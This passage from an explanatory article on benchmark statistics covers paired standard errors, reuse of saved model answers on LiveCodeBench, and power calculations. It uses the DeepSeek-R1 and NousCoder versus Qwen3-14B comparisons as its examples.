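|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 0 | 156.25 |
| 2 | 100% | 75% | 25 | 156.25 |
| 3 | 75% | 75% | 0 | 156.25 |
| 4 | 75% | 25% | 50 | 1,406.25 |
| 5 | 50% | 25% | 25 | 156.25 |
| 6 | 25% | 50% | −25 | 1,406.25 |
| 7 | 25% | 0% | 25 | 156.25 |
| 8 | 0% | 0% | 0 | 156.25 |
| **Mean or sum** | **56.25%** | **43.75%** | **12.5** | **3,750** |

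The paired standard error is sqrt(3,750 / (8 × 7)) = 8.2 points. Each model's own standard error is 13.2 points, so the unpaired calculation gives 18.6, more than twice as much. (Eight problems are far too few for a real comparison, and the factor of 1.96 would be too small for them.)

Pairing narrows the interval only when the two models tend to succeed on the same problems. If model A solved exactly the problems that model B failed, pairing would widen the interval. This is unlikely for two language models, especially for a model and the checkpoint it was trained from.

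A reader doesn't always need the results for every problem. Miller recommends that developers also publish the correlation r between the two models' results, because

SE(paired) = sqrt(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B).

Nous Research doesn't publish r. If r were 0.5, the standard error of the 7.08-point difference would fall from 3.17 to 2.24 points, and the interval would be 2.7 to 11.5. For the 2.56-point difference at equal context length, the interval would exclude zero only if r were above about 0.84, again using the single-attempt standard errors. An r that high is possible for such closely related models, so the results for each problem could show whether NousCoder's advantage at 40,960 tokens is more than chance, though they wouldn't remove the bias from selecting the best version on the same problems.

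### When saved answers are enough

An evaluator who saved the model's answers can fix some mismatches without running the model again, by changing steps that come after the model has finished writing. Jain and colleagues provide a script that uses saved LiveCodeBench results to recalculate the score for problems released between any two dates. Another script grades a file of saved programs, listed by problem.

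| Change | Are saved answers enough? |
|---|---|
| Narrower date window, or only the hard problems | yes |
| Corrected grader, more private tests or a different time limit | yes |
| Different averaging method, or fewer attempts | yes |
| Choosing among saved programs with the public tests | yes, if the evaluator saved several per problem |
| New answer-extraction rule | yes, if the evaluator saved the full replies |
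| Wider date window | only for problems that the model has already attempted |
| Lower token limit | usually, by cutting off the saved replies |
| Higher token limit | no |
| Different prompt, temperature or reasoning effort | no |
| Tools or execution feedback | no |
| Different model version or provider | no |

LiveCodeBench's code has two options for reusing saved answers. With `--continue_existing`, the software grades the answers again. With `--continue_existing_with_eval`, it keeps their old grades, so a correction to the grader would not change them.

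An evaluator who changes the prompt or tools has to generate new answers, because the change can affect every step of the model's work. A model with a Python interpreter may choose a different method from the start, so its old answers don't show what it would have done. If the model wasn't told its token limit, an evaluator can simulate a lower one by cutting off saved replies, as Gao and colleagues did. Saved replies can't be used to simulate a higher limit, because the rest of a cut-off reply was never generated.

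In the DeepSeek-R1 case, if Vals AI kept the results for each problem, it could remove two of the largest mismatches without running the model again, by selecting the problems from August 2024 to January 2025 and weighting them equally. A score near 65.9% would suggest that the difference in problems and averaging caused most of the gap. If the score stayed near 70%, the next thing to check would be the model version, which Vals AI should be able to find in its own records.

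The NousCoder comparison requires running Qwen3-14B on all 454 problems at 81,920 tokens, which means generating 3,632 new answers at eight attempts per problem. Redoing only the answers that reached the old limit may not be enough, because Nous Research extended the context with YaRN, a method that changes how a model represents the positions of tokens, so the shorter answers could change too.

Before paying for a re-run, an evaluator should check that it could detect a difference of the expected size. Miller gives a formula for the smallest difference that a paired test will find at least 80% of the time:

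δ = 2.8 × sqrt((ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K) / n).

Here ω² is the variance of the true difference from problem to problem, σ_A² and σ_B² are the average variances between attempts at the same problem, and K is the number of attempts. If each model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the two models' chances have a correlation of 0.5, ω² is 1/12 and the other two variances are 1/6. On 454 problems, δ is then 8.5 points with one attempt per problem and 4.6 with eight. A test of that size would probably confirm a 7-point gain but could easily miss a 2.6-point gain. Two closely related models should have a smaller ω², and the evaluator can estimate ω² from the saved answers before starting the run.
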